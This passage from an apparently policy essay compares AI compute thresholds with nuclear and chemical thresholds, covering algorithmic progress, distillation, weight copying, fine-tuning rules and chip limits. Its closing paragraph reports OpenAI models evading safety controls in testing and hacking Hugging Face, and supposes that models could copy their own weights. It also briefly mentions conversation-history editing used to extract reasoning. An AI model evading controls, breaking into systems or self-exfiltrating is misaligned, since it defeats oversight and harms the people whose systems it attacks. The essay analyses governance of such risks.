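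Data centres that already provided this much compute to the restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that carry on without one "may face future export restrictions". The US government can't seize rented compute, so it would respond to misuse by blocking the data centre from getting more chips.

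## Whether a fixed number keeps its meaning as methods improve

A threshold of 8 kg of plutonium means nearly the same thing from year to year, but a training compute threshold such as 10^26 operations does not, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Estimates of that reduction range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year. Even perfect records of chip-hours would not correct for this, because they would give a regulator only the total compute used.

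### Where the nuclear figure comes from

When a plutonium nucleus splits, it releases about three neutrons. Each may fly out of the metal, be absorbed by a nucleus without splitting it, or split another nucleus. The reaction dies out if, on average, fewer than one of the three splits another nucleus, and grows explosively if more than one does. A bigger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so at some size the average reaches exactly one. The mass at that size is called the critical mass, and it is about 10 kg for a bare sphere of plutonium-239.

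A bomb's design can reduce the critical mass. A shell of dense metal around the plutonium sphere reflects neutrons back into it. Explosives can also compress the sphere, and because the critical mass falls with the square of the density, doubling the density cuts it to a quarter. The Nagasaki bomb used both methods and contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

The IAEA has kept its 8 kg threshold since the 1970s, and critics have long complained that it ignores what weapon designers have learned since then. In 1995, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled designer could get a one-kiloton explosion from about 1 kg and that the agency should lower its threshold to 1 kg. So even this threshold depends on a judgement about the bomb-maker's skill. But after half a century of weapons design, the dispute is over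 a factor of eight, and nuclear physics keeps the figure from falling much further.

### Where the compute figures come from

Nothing in AI training corresponds to the point where a chain reaction starts to grow. The scaling laws that connect compute to prediction error are smooth curves, usually of this form:

loss = E + A / C^α

A language model's error can be written as E + A/C^α, where C is training compute, E is the error that no model can avoid because language is partly unpredictable, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured α at 0.093 in small experiments, which means that every tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the error above E. A model that was 0.50 above E at 10^24 FLOP would be 0.40 above it at 10^25 and 0.33 above it at 10^26. Because the percentage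 is the same all along the curve, no point on it is a better place for a legal threshold than any other.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests follows a simple power law in the training budget, provided the ratio of training text to parameters stays fixed. That makes abilities easier to forecast than Hooker feared, but it also removes the most obvious natural place for a threshold, which was a sudden jump in practical ability like the one in GPT-3's arithmetic.

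Lawmakers based AI compute thresholds on the size of existing models. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The European threshold of 10^25 is about half of that, and the American threshold of 10^26 is about five times as much. In effect, the European threshold covered models about as large as the best one known, while the American threshold covered only models larger than any that had been tested. Lawmakers can reasonably want to know about models of unprecedented size, but 10^26 FLOP stopped being unprecedented once developers had built several models above it.

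An arbitrary threshold can still keep its meaning. Because of its chemistry, a tonne of thiodiglycol can make at most 1.3 tonnes of mustard gas, however much technique improves. No similar rule limits what a developer can get out of 10^26 operations, so a compute threshold set at that number can lose its meaning.

### Measuring progress in methods

Researchers measure improvements in methods as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute an old method would need to match a new one. If a new method does with 10^25 FLOP what used to take 10^26, the gain is ten.

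The most quoted estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). According to Epoch AI's summary, they compared the performance of 231 language models with their dates and sizes. They fitted a scaling law in which methods improve at a steady exponential rate, so the same parameters and text count for more each year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year, and fell by a factor of roughly 22,000 from 2012 to 2023.

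Anson Ho, who co-wrote the study, has since criticized it in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI. The model assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date, which Ho calls clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the true growth rate as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5× to 64× a year. The study also covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, the year the first compute threshold took effect.

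To find where the factor of 22,000 came from, Gundlach and colleagues swapped older components into a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested accounted for 7.9× at small scale. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters for each token raised the total to about 76×.

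They found that most of the rest depends on scale. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a 2017 design that displaced an older one called the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the trend continues to the training budgets of 2023, the factor is 352. A later change in how developers divide compute between parameters and training text contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total of about 3,360. The two changes that depend on size account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

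The extrapolation is long because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The result for 2023 also depends heavily on a small difference between two fitted exponents. Ho takes the result seriously but doesn't consider the matter settled.

If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, the history gives less reason to expect thresholds to decay at the same rate. The Transformer dates from 2017 and the better division of compute from 2022, so lawmakers' numbers already reflected both discoveries, which developers can't make again. Gundlach and colleagues also show that the old baseline can mislead. They consider a series of modern models that grow each year, whose efficiency appears to rise 63% a year when compared with an LSTM but doesn't rise at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

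### Newer estimates

Studies of more recent models mostly find faster progress, though they don't all measure the same thing.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Some of these lines rest on very few models, which can distort the rate. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with a fifth of the compute. As an annual rate, that would be a 5^12-fold reduction, or about 244 million-fold. According to the full version of MIRI's post, the analysis also omits many proprietary models for lack of good compute estimates, though this probably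 makes progress look slower.

Catch-up is the right thing to measure for a legal threshold. A regulator wants to know when last year's most dangerous capability will be achievable with less compute than the threshold, and it matters little whether the saving came from a better algorithm, cleaner data or imitation of a stronger model. Ho suspects that better data accounts for much of the saving.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model to reach a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After restricting the data to open models and dividing out cheaper hardware, it attributes about 3× a year to better methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, compares this figure with the eight-month halving and a guess of 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and finds that the three nearly agree. That agreement is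 weaker evidence than it appears, because the halving is about training, the 3× figure is about running costs, and Amodei's figure is a guess.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a low figure of about 1.6× a year for models of a fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data. GPT-2 provides another check. It cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019, and the open-source project nanochat can now train a better model for about $73, according to a nanochat calculation reproduced in Willison (2026). The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year, partly because computing became cheaper. GPT-2 was small, so this slow progress fits the finding that small models gain least from better methods.

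| Source | What it covers | Reduction in compute per year | Months for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed model size and data | 1.6× | 59 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, extrapolated | 2.1× | 37 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 27 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running costs of open models | 3× | 25 |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's best guess, 2026) | All training | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | 12 (7 to 40) |
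| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 10 to 7 |

There are also rumours from AI companies of tenfold gains, and Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how the companies calculate such figures. Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and works out that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it. It reports a gain of about three. But some of that gain may depend on the larger size of the run. With only the 10^25 FLOP used the year before, the new methods might match what the old methods would do with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5. Davidson invented these numbers and thinks the real difference between the two gains is probably small. By the same reasoning, the gain would be smaller still for someone who only wants to match last year's model with less compute.

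### How quickly a threshold wears out

A fall to one tenth takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, halvings:

8 months × 3.32 ≈ 27 months

Ho now guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP in January 2027 would need 10^25 by January 2028. On the slower estimate of a tenfold fall every 27 months, it would need 10^25 by April 2029.

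The same calculation can be done for the 37 months between October 2023, when President Biden's order set the American figure, and December 2026. If the compute needed halved every eight months, what took 10^26 FLOP at the start would take about 4 × 10^24 at the end, which is below the European threshold as well. At tenfold a year, it would take 8 × 10^22, which is below even the figure at which the EU's lighter duties begin. At fiftyfold a year, the top of Ho's range, it would take 6 × 10^20, or three A100 chips running at full speed for a week. This last result is very hard to believe, which suggests that the highest rates describe short bursts or particular tests rather than capability in general over three years.

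If the significant quantity of plutonium had shrunk at even the eight-month halving rate, it would have fallen from 8 kg to about 320 grams over those 37 months. The expected measurement error at a plant like Rokkasho would then be around 250 bombs' worth of plutonium a year instead of ten.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish published a post about how much compute the company uses to train its models, information that leading labs normally keep secret. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used for Claude models. He said that most of those released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

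McCandlish concluded that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than people expected, since much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. As AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, McCandlish expects that progress could speed up without much larger training runs. In McCandlish's view, compute remains an important foundation, but regulators should also look at what models can do and at how fast AI is accelerating research. McCandlish said that a rule that relies on 10^26 alone can miss powerful models, and that an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face had fallen outside regulation for this reason.

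Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, a proposal that others dispute. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models and thinks it may affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Companies have an interest in advertising their efficiency, but Anthropic was arguing for a rule that would cover more of its own products, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

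Willison (2025) reported in March that Anthropic did not consider Claude Sonnet 3.7 a 10^26 FLOP model and had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training it, and that future models would be much bigger. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model.

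McCandlish's post did not give a total for any individual model, list which models were above the threshold, or explain how the compute was counted. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread, reports that McCandlish later confirmed that the figures include reinforcement learning. But if a company trains a small model partly on text generated by a larger one, someone still has to decide whether to count the larger model's computation. The EU counts it, so the same model might be under a threshold by an American count and over it by a European one.

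"Most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting the claim. He guessed that the first version of Fable 5 used 3 × 10^26, and that methods from 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of about three, so a new model of the same quality would need around 10^26. If he is right, the American threshold still covers the very best models, but only barely.

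Even on that reading, the disclosure is awkward for anyone relying on the 10^26 threshold, because California requires no transparency report for a model below it, however capable the model is. backslashN thinks the problem is worse for treaties. Plan A would make discoveries about algorithms public because it expects inspectors to be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models take less compute than Plan A assumes, smaller clusters matter sooner, and a pause that depends on watching clusters can't last as long.

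### Capability added after training

Better methods change how much capability a training run yields. Reasoning models have also shifted some of the work from training to use. They write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and they generally do better on hard problems when they can write more steps.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the consequences depend on where the extra inference happens. If it happens when customers use the model, he says, it could derail the whole approach of governing AI through training thresholds. If it happens inside the lab, as part of a more elaborate training programme, the effects are harder to predict and could range from a revival of the old pattern of scaling to a form of self-improvement.

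The earlier example model, with 400 billion parameters, uses 8 × 10^14 FLOP to write a plain answer of 1,000 tokens. If it instead makes a thousand separate attempts, each with 50,000 tokens of reasoning, and keeps the best, it uses 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 50,000 times as much. None of this compute counts toward any of the legal thresholds. The developer also can't include it in an estimate before training, because the amount depends on what each customer is willing to pay.

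Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved capability about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, which is as large as the gap between the European and American thresholds. More recently, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model, o3. The two had roughly the same loss after pre-training, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

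Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference, since the model has to produce many answers before the software can reward the good ones. The American state laws count those operations, so they capture at least part of the shift inside the lab, but they don't count inference after release. A regulator could count that only by monitoring use of the model, which is much more intrusive than asking for one number about a finished training run.

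Ord's argument weakens the case for controlling chips less than the case for training thresholds. If the best results need a lot of computing for every answer, a thief who steals a model still needs a data centre to get full value from it. Publishing the weights also matters less. Knowing where the chips are would still help an inspector, even if the size of the training run no longer mattered.

### Loss instead of compute

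In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing limits on a different quantity, pre-training loss, along with other measurements. Labs would adopt common limits, and each lab would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some milestone (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

Loss has an advantage over FLOP as a yardstick because a limit on loss doesn't become outdated as training methods improve, as a limit on compute does. If a new method makes training ten times as efficient, the same compute produces a lower loss, and the model reaches the limit sooner. This advantage could be large. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) used OpenAI's own figures to find that the loss of its models had been falling about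 seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025.

Larger training runs also reduce loss, so methods weren't necessarily improving seven times as fast. gw (2026), replying to METR in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, and then its models benefited from two years of ordinary research and a backlog of unused computing power at about the same time. Nobody outside the company can separate the effects of research and computing power without knowing how much compute each model took.

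Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the proposal but points out that pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 would look nearly identical to a regulator who measured only loss. Lorica reports that Anthropic also worries that a limit on pre-training would push labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. A loss threshold would therefore keep its meaning as pre-training becomes more efficient, but not as the methods used after pre-training improve.

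### Who gains from efficiency

The best defense of compute thresholds came before most of this evidence. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that greater efficiency has two effects. More people can afford to train a model of a given quality, which they call the access effect, and everyone can train a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

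Suppose a new method is ten times as efficient. A university that can afford 10^23 FLOP can now build a model that used to take 10^24, and a company that can afford 10^26 can build one that would have taken 10^27. The university can now match last year's models, but the company can build more capable ones, so it will probably still be the first to run into any new danger. Regulators who watch the largest developers would therefore get some warning before a dangerous ability spreads, and could use the time to prepare defences.

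Gundlach and colleagues' results strengthen this reply, because the company would gain more than the university if new methods work best at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, a cap on compute would eventually cap capability too, even if researchers kept improving the algorithms.

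Anthropic's disclosure shows that the world isn't quite like that. Several frontier models came from runs that were not especially large by 2026 standards, but Anthropic uses a lot of compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A run below 10^26 FLOP would cost tens of millions of dollars at the rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, so any one such run can account for very little of that spending. Companies also need chips for experiments, failed attempts and serving customers.

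Pilz, Heim and Brown's claim about large investors in compute holds up better after the disclosure than the legal thresholds do. A leading company still needs enormous computing power, but its best model may come from a fairly modest training run. This favours rules based on everything a company does with its chips, which Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed for other reasons.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reaches a similar conclusion from a simple model of research:

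software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI systems. If AI quadrupled the effective number of researchers but the company could not buy more chips for experiments, progress would be only about 2.1 times as fast. With four times the chips as well, it would be four times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours restricting research compute, which would slow the discovery of better methods and so protect a threshold on training. The exponents behind these figures are another researcher's modelling assumption, though Tadepalli says the main result doesn't depend on them.

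The reply from Pilz, Heim and Brown works better for laws meant to monitor the leading developers than for laws aimed at a particular danger. Suppose that a model good enough to guide a novice through making a pathogen takes 10^26 FLOP to train this year. The leading labs will have better models in three years, but a model as good as this year's will still be enough for the novice. Pilz, Heim and Brown accept this, and say that governments have to prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available.

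### A difference of speed, and partly of kind

Nuclear technology has improved too, but that never ruined its thresholds. The old American enrichment plants pushed uranium gas through porous barriers and used about 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each separative work unit (SWU), while a modern centrifuge plant uses around 50. But a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium still takes about 5,000 SWU, because that number depends on the proportions of the two isotopes and not on the machine. Better centrifuges make each SWU cheaper, just as better chips make each FLOP cheaper, but neither changes how many units the job takes.

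The nuclear counterpart of a better training method is a better bomb design, which reduces the amount of material needed. On the critics' figures, better designs have cut the plutonium needed for a bomb by a factor of eight since the 1940s. Better training methods seem to cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of ten every one to three years. For a law that only requires reports, the difference is mainly one of speed. The threshold becomes inaccurate in a predictable direction, and officials can correct it if they update it often enough.

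For a ban, the difference is closer to one of kind than of degree. Every plutonium bomb needs some kilograms of plutonium, however skilled its designers are. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the compute needed to train a dangerous model, and developers can replace some of that compute with better data, more reinforcement learning or more computing when the model runs. There must be some minimum, but it may well be low enough to reach with machines that no inspector could find. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored would need about two years to reach the amount of training compute it bans. After a tenfold gain in training efficiency, they could produce an equally capable model in about ten weeks, which is why the treaty would also restrict research on training methods.

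## What follows from the free copying of weights

A training threshold applies while a developer is making a model. The finished model is a file, and copying it takes no training compute, so the threshold does not limit how many copies exist. Nuclear and chemical materials are different because every bomb needs its own supply.

A store of 80 kg of plutonium contains ten significant quantities. A country that builds ten bombs from it has to separate more plutonium before it can build an eleventh, so a limit on plutonium also limits warheads, even if inspectors never see a warhead. The same is true of mustard gas, because an army that wants twice as much gas needs twice as much thiodiglycol.

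Training is a one-off cost. If a developer spends 10^26 FLOP on a model and runs a million copies of it, the training comes to 10^20 FLOP per copy, which a single A100 could perform in under four days. Making the copies is quick as well. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. On a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, sending it takes:

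8 × 10^12 / 10^10 = 800 seconds ≈ 13 minutes

A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, which the sender still has. A government that allowed each developer one large training run a year would limit the number of different models, but not the number of people who had them.

### Bomb designs and model weights

Sastry and colleagues otherwise defend the comparison with uranium, but they concede that nuclear history has "no obvious parallels" to the release of model weights. Hatz repeats the point and adds that released weights could undermine hardware-based controls.

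A bomb design can be copied as easily as a file of model weights. It can also be worked out from public literature. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to do this, and they had a credible design within three years. But a design alone doesn't give a country a weapon. Libya bought centrifuges and bomb drawings from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and gave up its programme in 2003 without having enriched enough uranium for a weapon. Sastry and colleagues cite two 2014 works, by R. Scott Kemp and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, for the general claim that information about weapon designs is often not enough.

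A paper describing a training method is the closest thing in AI to a bomb design. Its readers still have to find the chips and pay for the training run. Weights are the result of that expensive run, so they are more like enriched uranium than a bomb design. Sastry and colleagues conclude that developers need strong cybersecurity and that governments should act before such weights are widely available.

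Even with a copy of the weights, information isn't enough to cause some kinds of harm. Someone who learns from a model how to grow a pathogen still needs a laboratory, ingredients and practical skill. A model that breaks into computers doesn't face this obstacle, because the attack is itself software. Free copying is therefore a more immediate problem for hacking than for biological weapons, at least while laboratory work needs skilled people.

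### Open release

Developers often give weights away. Horowitz and Kahn point out in AI Frontiers that companies have commercial reasons to make their models widely available, while nobody has such reasons to do the same with plutonium. After publishing weights, a developer can take down its own copy but can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

The most capable models are mostly closed, so the practical question is how long only closed models have those abilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

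Other measurements show a similar gap between open and closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months from Epoch AI and calculates 4.4 months itself, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. With a 4.4-month gap, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. Mozilla advocates for open AI, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, one of the areas that matter most for safety. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model in this area, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as closed models had half a year earlier.

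These open-weight developers trained their own models, so a compute threshold could have applied to their training runs as well as to the earlier ones. But methods improve, so the later model may need less compute than the earlier one and fall below the threshold. If the later model does exceed the threshold, a regulator has to act before the developer publishes the weights.

A US executive order of 3 June 2026 required a framework for testing advanced AI models before release. In August, officials previewed a voluntary version for AI companies that exempted open-weight models, although they said they were considering including them, according to *SCOOP*, a report for the Daily Signal (Mitchell, 2026). The exemption leaves a gap because testing before release is more valuable for open-weight models. If a developer finds a dangerous fault after release, it can fix or withdraw a closed model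 but not an open-weight one.

### Theft

Nuclear accounting detects theft by checking for missing material. If a thief takes 8 kg of plutonium, the store will be 8 kg short. This method doesn't work for model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave every file in place. A company therefore has to catch the thief in the act or notice unusual network traffic.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which the government never enforced, was meant to slow such thefts by limiting the flow of data. It required approved data-centre operators to store the most advanced weights on dedicated machines and work out how much information each connection to those machines needed to carry. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one that only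 answers customers' questions.

Copying a one-terabyte model over six months means sending about 63 kilobytes a second, roughly 20,000 times slower than the connection in the earlier example. That is only about 16,000 tokens of text a second, and a popular chatbot sends out far more. A speed limit alone therefore can't protect a model with many customers, which is why the rule also required operators to restrict what the connection could carry.

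### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The current dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's model without permission, often through false accounts (Hansen, 2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*).

A compute threshold barely reflects what the copying developer gains. Suppose the developer collects 10 billion tokens of answers from a trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion of its parameters for each token. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, producing those answers takes 10^21 FLOP, or a hundred-thousandth of the American threshold. The EU counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this amount would hardly change the total. Nobody can enrich their own uranium by examining someone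 else's, so nuclear technology has no counterpart.

Distillation, or training one model on the output of another, is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to distil American models, partly to make up for restrictions on chips (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

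The owner of the stronger model can do more about distillation than about a stolen file, because the answers used for distillation come from its own servers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the company responded by separating its models from one another more strictly and by preventing users from altering a conversation's history, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning.

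There is some evidence that such defences work, though it comes from one person's account of one model. The Chinese company Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed that date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. The article also reports that Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. So even companies that can learn from American models still need a lot of chips.

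The US government has mostly left this problem to the companies. Zhou writes that, as of mid-October, the government had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it. Hansen wants Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and the Commerce Department to put Chinese labs involved in distillation on the Entity List, its export blacklist.

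### Starting from someone else's model

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it further gets a head start, like a country that begins a bomb programme with partly enriched uranium. Starting with 3.67% uranium saves three-quarters of the enrichment work. Starting with an open-weight model can save even more, because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the training compute. For changes that fine-tuning can make, the original developer has already done about 99% of the work.

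Making a bomb also uses up a country's partly enriched uranium, so the country has to find more for the next one, whereas any number of people can start from the same model.

Nuclear inspectors count low-enriched uranium as well as bomb-grade uranium because it gives a head start on making bomb-grade material. The IAEA's significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, compared with 25 kg in bomb-grade uranium. The EU's AI Act raises a similar question of whether someone who modifies an existing model counts as the provider of a new model, with a provider's legal duties, or as just another user of the old one.

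According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a high figure so that most companies that adapt models would have no new duties. Those that exceed it have duties only for their modification. The test doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any further training by that company is part of the same model's lifecycle.

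Someone who modifies a model may not know how much compute the original took to train. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold for the modification is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields.

For the example model of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the limits work out as follows:

| Situation | Compute for the modification |
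|---|---|
| Typical fine-tuning, at 1% of the original | 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| EU limit if the original's compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| EU limit if the original's compute is known | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

A company could therefore use 10^25 FLOP to modify this model without counting as a provider, although training a new model with slightly more than that would bring the company under the EU's heaviest duties. The rule is also more than three times as strict for a modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute as for one who does.

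Using a share of the original compute is a reasonable way to decide who is responsible for a model. A business that trains a downloaded model on its product catalogue shouldn't have to answer for everything else the model can do. But the share doesn't indicate how dangerous the modification is. A small amount of training on virology data, or training that removes a model's habit of refusing harmful requests, would use far less than one-third of the original compute.

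The AI Diffusion Rule used a similar share. Outside a list of trusted countries, approved operators needed permission to train the most advanced models, but they could fine-tune existing ones without it if this took no more than 25% of the original training operations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead sets a fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training, whatever the size of the original. For the example model, that is 1/120 of the EU's limit and would prohibit even typical fine-tuning of a model that large.

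### Copies still need chips

The main reply to the copying argument is that weights must run on chips to do anything, so the supply of chips limits how many copies can run at once.

The trillion-parameter model from the distillation example uses 50 billion parameters for each token, so each token takes:

2 × 5 × 10^10 = 10^11 FLOP

Chips generate text well below their rated speed, partly because they spend much of the time moving data in and out of memory. At a tenth of its rated speed, an H100 performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, enough to generate 1,000 tokens a second. If each working copy of the model generates 100 tokens a second, one chip can run ten copies, and a million copies need 100,000 chips. Based on the power figures for Amazon's cluster, a site that size would use about 125 megawatts before cooling, so it would be hard to hide.

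The same 100,000 chips, which run more efficiently in training, could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month. A site that can train a model at the American threshold can therefore run a vast number of copies of it. Inspectors at such sites would be watching most of the places where someone could use a stolen model on a very large scale. A thief with only a few chips would have the same model as the developer but could run far fewer copies.

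The supply of chips limits how many copies of a model can run at once, much as the supply of plutonium limits how many warheads a country can build. An army that wants twice as many AI analysts needs about twice as many chips. The limit matters most for uses that require a lot of AI labour, such as running a large part of an economy or automating research. Reasoning models tighten it because they use more tokens for each task, while more efficient models and chips loosen it.

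Some harms need very little AI labour, and there the limit is weak:

| Use | Compute | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| A million copies of the trillion-parameter model for a day | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 100,000 H100s |
| One long job of a million tokens on the same model | 10^17 FLOP | 13 H100s for under three hours |
| One 1,000-token answer from an 8-billion-parameter model | 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP | A laptop for about 16 seconds |

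The long job needs 13 chips because the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The chips would be idle most of the time, since the job uses only a billionth of the compute in a training run at the American threshold. A limit on chips wouldn't prevent someone from running such a job, even if it could find a way into a hospital's network or solve a difficult step in making a weapon.

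Even the draft treaty would leave this possibility open. It allows anyone to keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. Those have enough memory for the whole model and could run about 160 copies at a time. Lowering the limit would help with large models but not with an 8-billion-parameter one, which takes up 8 gigabytes and fits in an ordinary computer's memory.

### Toxins and pathogens

The law on dangerous germs may be a better precedent for model weights than nuclear and chemical law, because germs can multiply and nuclear and chemical materials can't.

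The United States regulates the pathogens and toxins it considers most dangerous as "select agents", but it sets minimum quantities only for the toxins. Ricin and botulinum toxin come from living things but can't reproduce, and a scientist who holds no more than 1 gram of ricin, or 1 milligram of botulinum toxin, is exempt from most of the rules. A laboratory with a single vial of live Ebola virus has to register, because anyone with the right equipment could grow more from it.

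The exemptions for pathogens depend on what the organism can do. The government excludes certain weakened strains from its list, including the Sterne strain of anthrax, which vets use as a livestock vaccine. The list does include genetic material that could produce some of the most dangerous viruses, even if nobody has made a virus from it.

A similar rule for AI would regulate a model according to its abilities, however many copies existed. Training compute would at most be a first filter, because it measures the work that went into making the model, and regulators don't control anthrax according to the work that went into growing it.

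Pathogen law also relies on conditions that AI lacks. Fewer than 300 American organisations have registered to hold select agents, whereas millions of people download open-weight models. Live samples need freezers and trained staff, while a file of model weights needs only a disk. A laboratory also has to get approval before it sends a sample to another laboratory.

Unlike germs, weight files also don't normally copy themselves, but that difference could shrink. Hansen writes that in July 2026, OpenAI models got around safety controls during testing and hacked the company Hugging Face. A model that can break into other companies' computers might also be able to copy its own weights to them.

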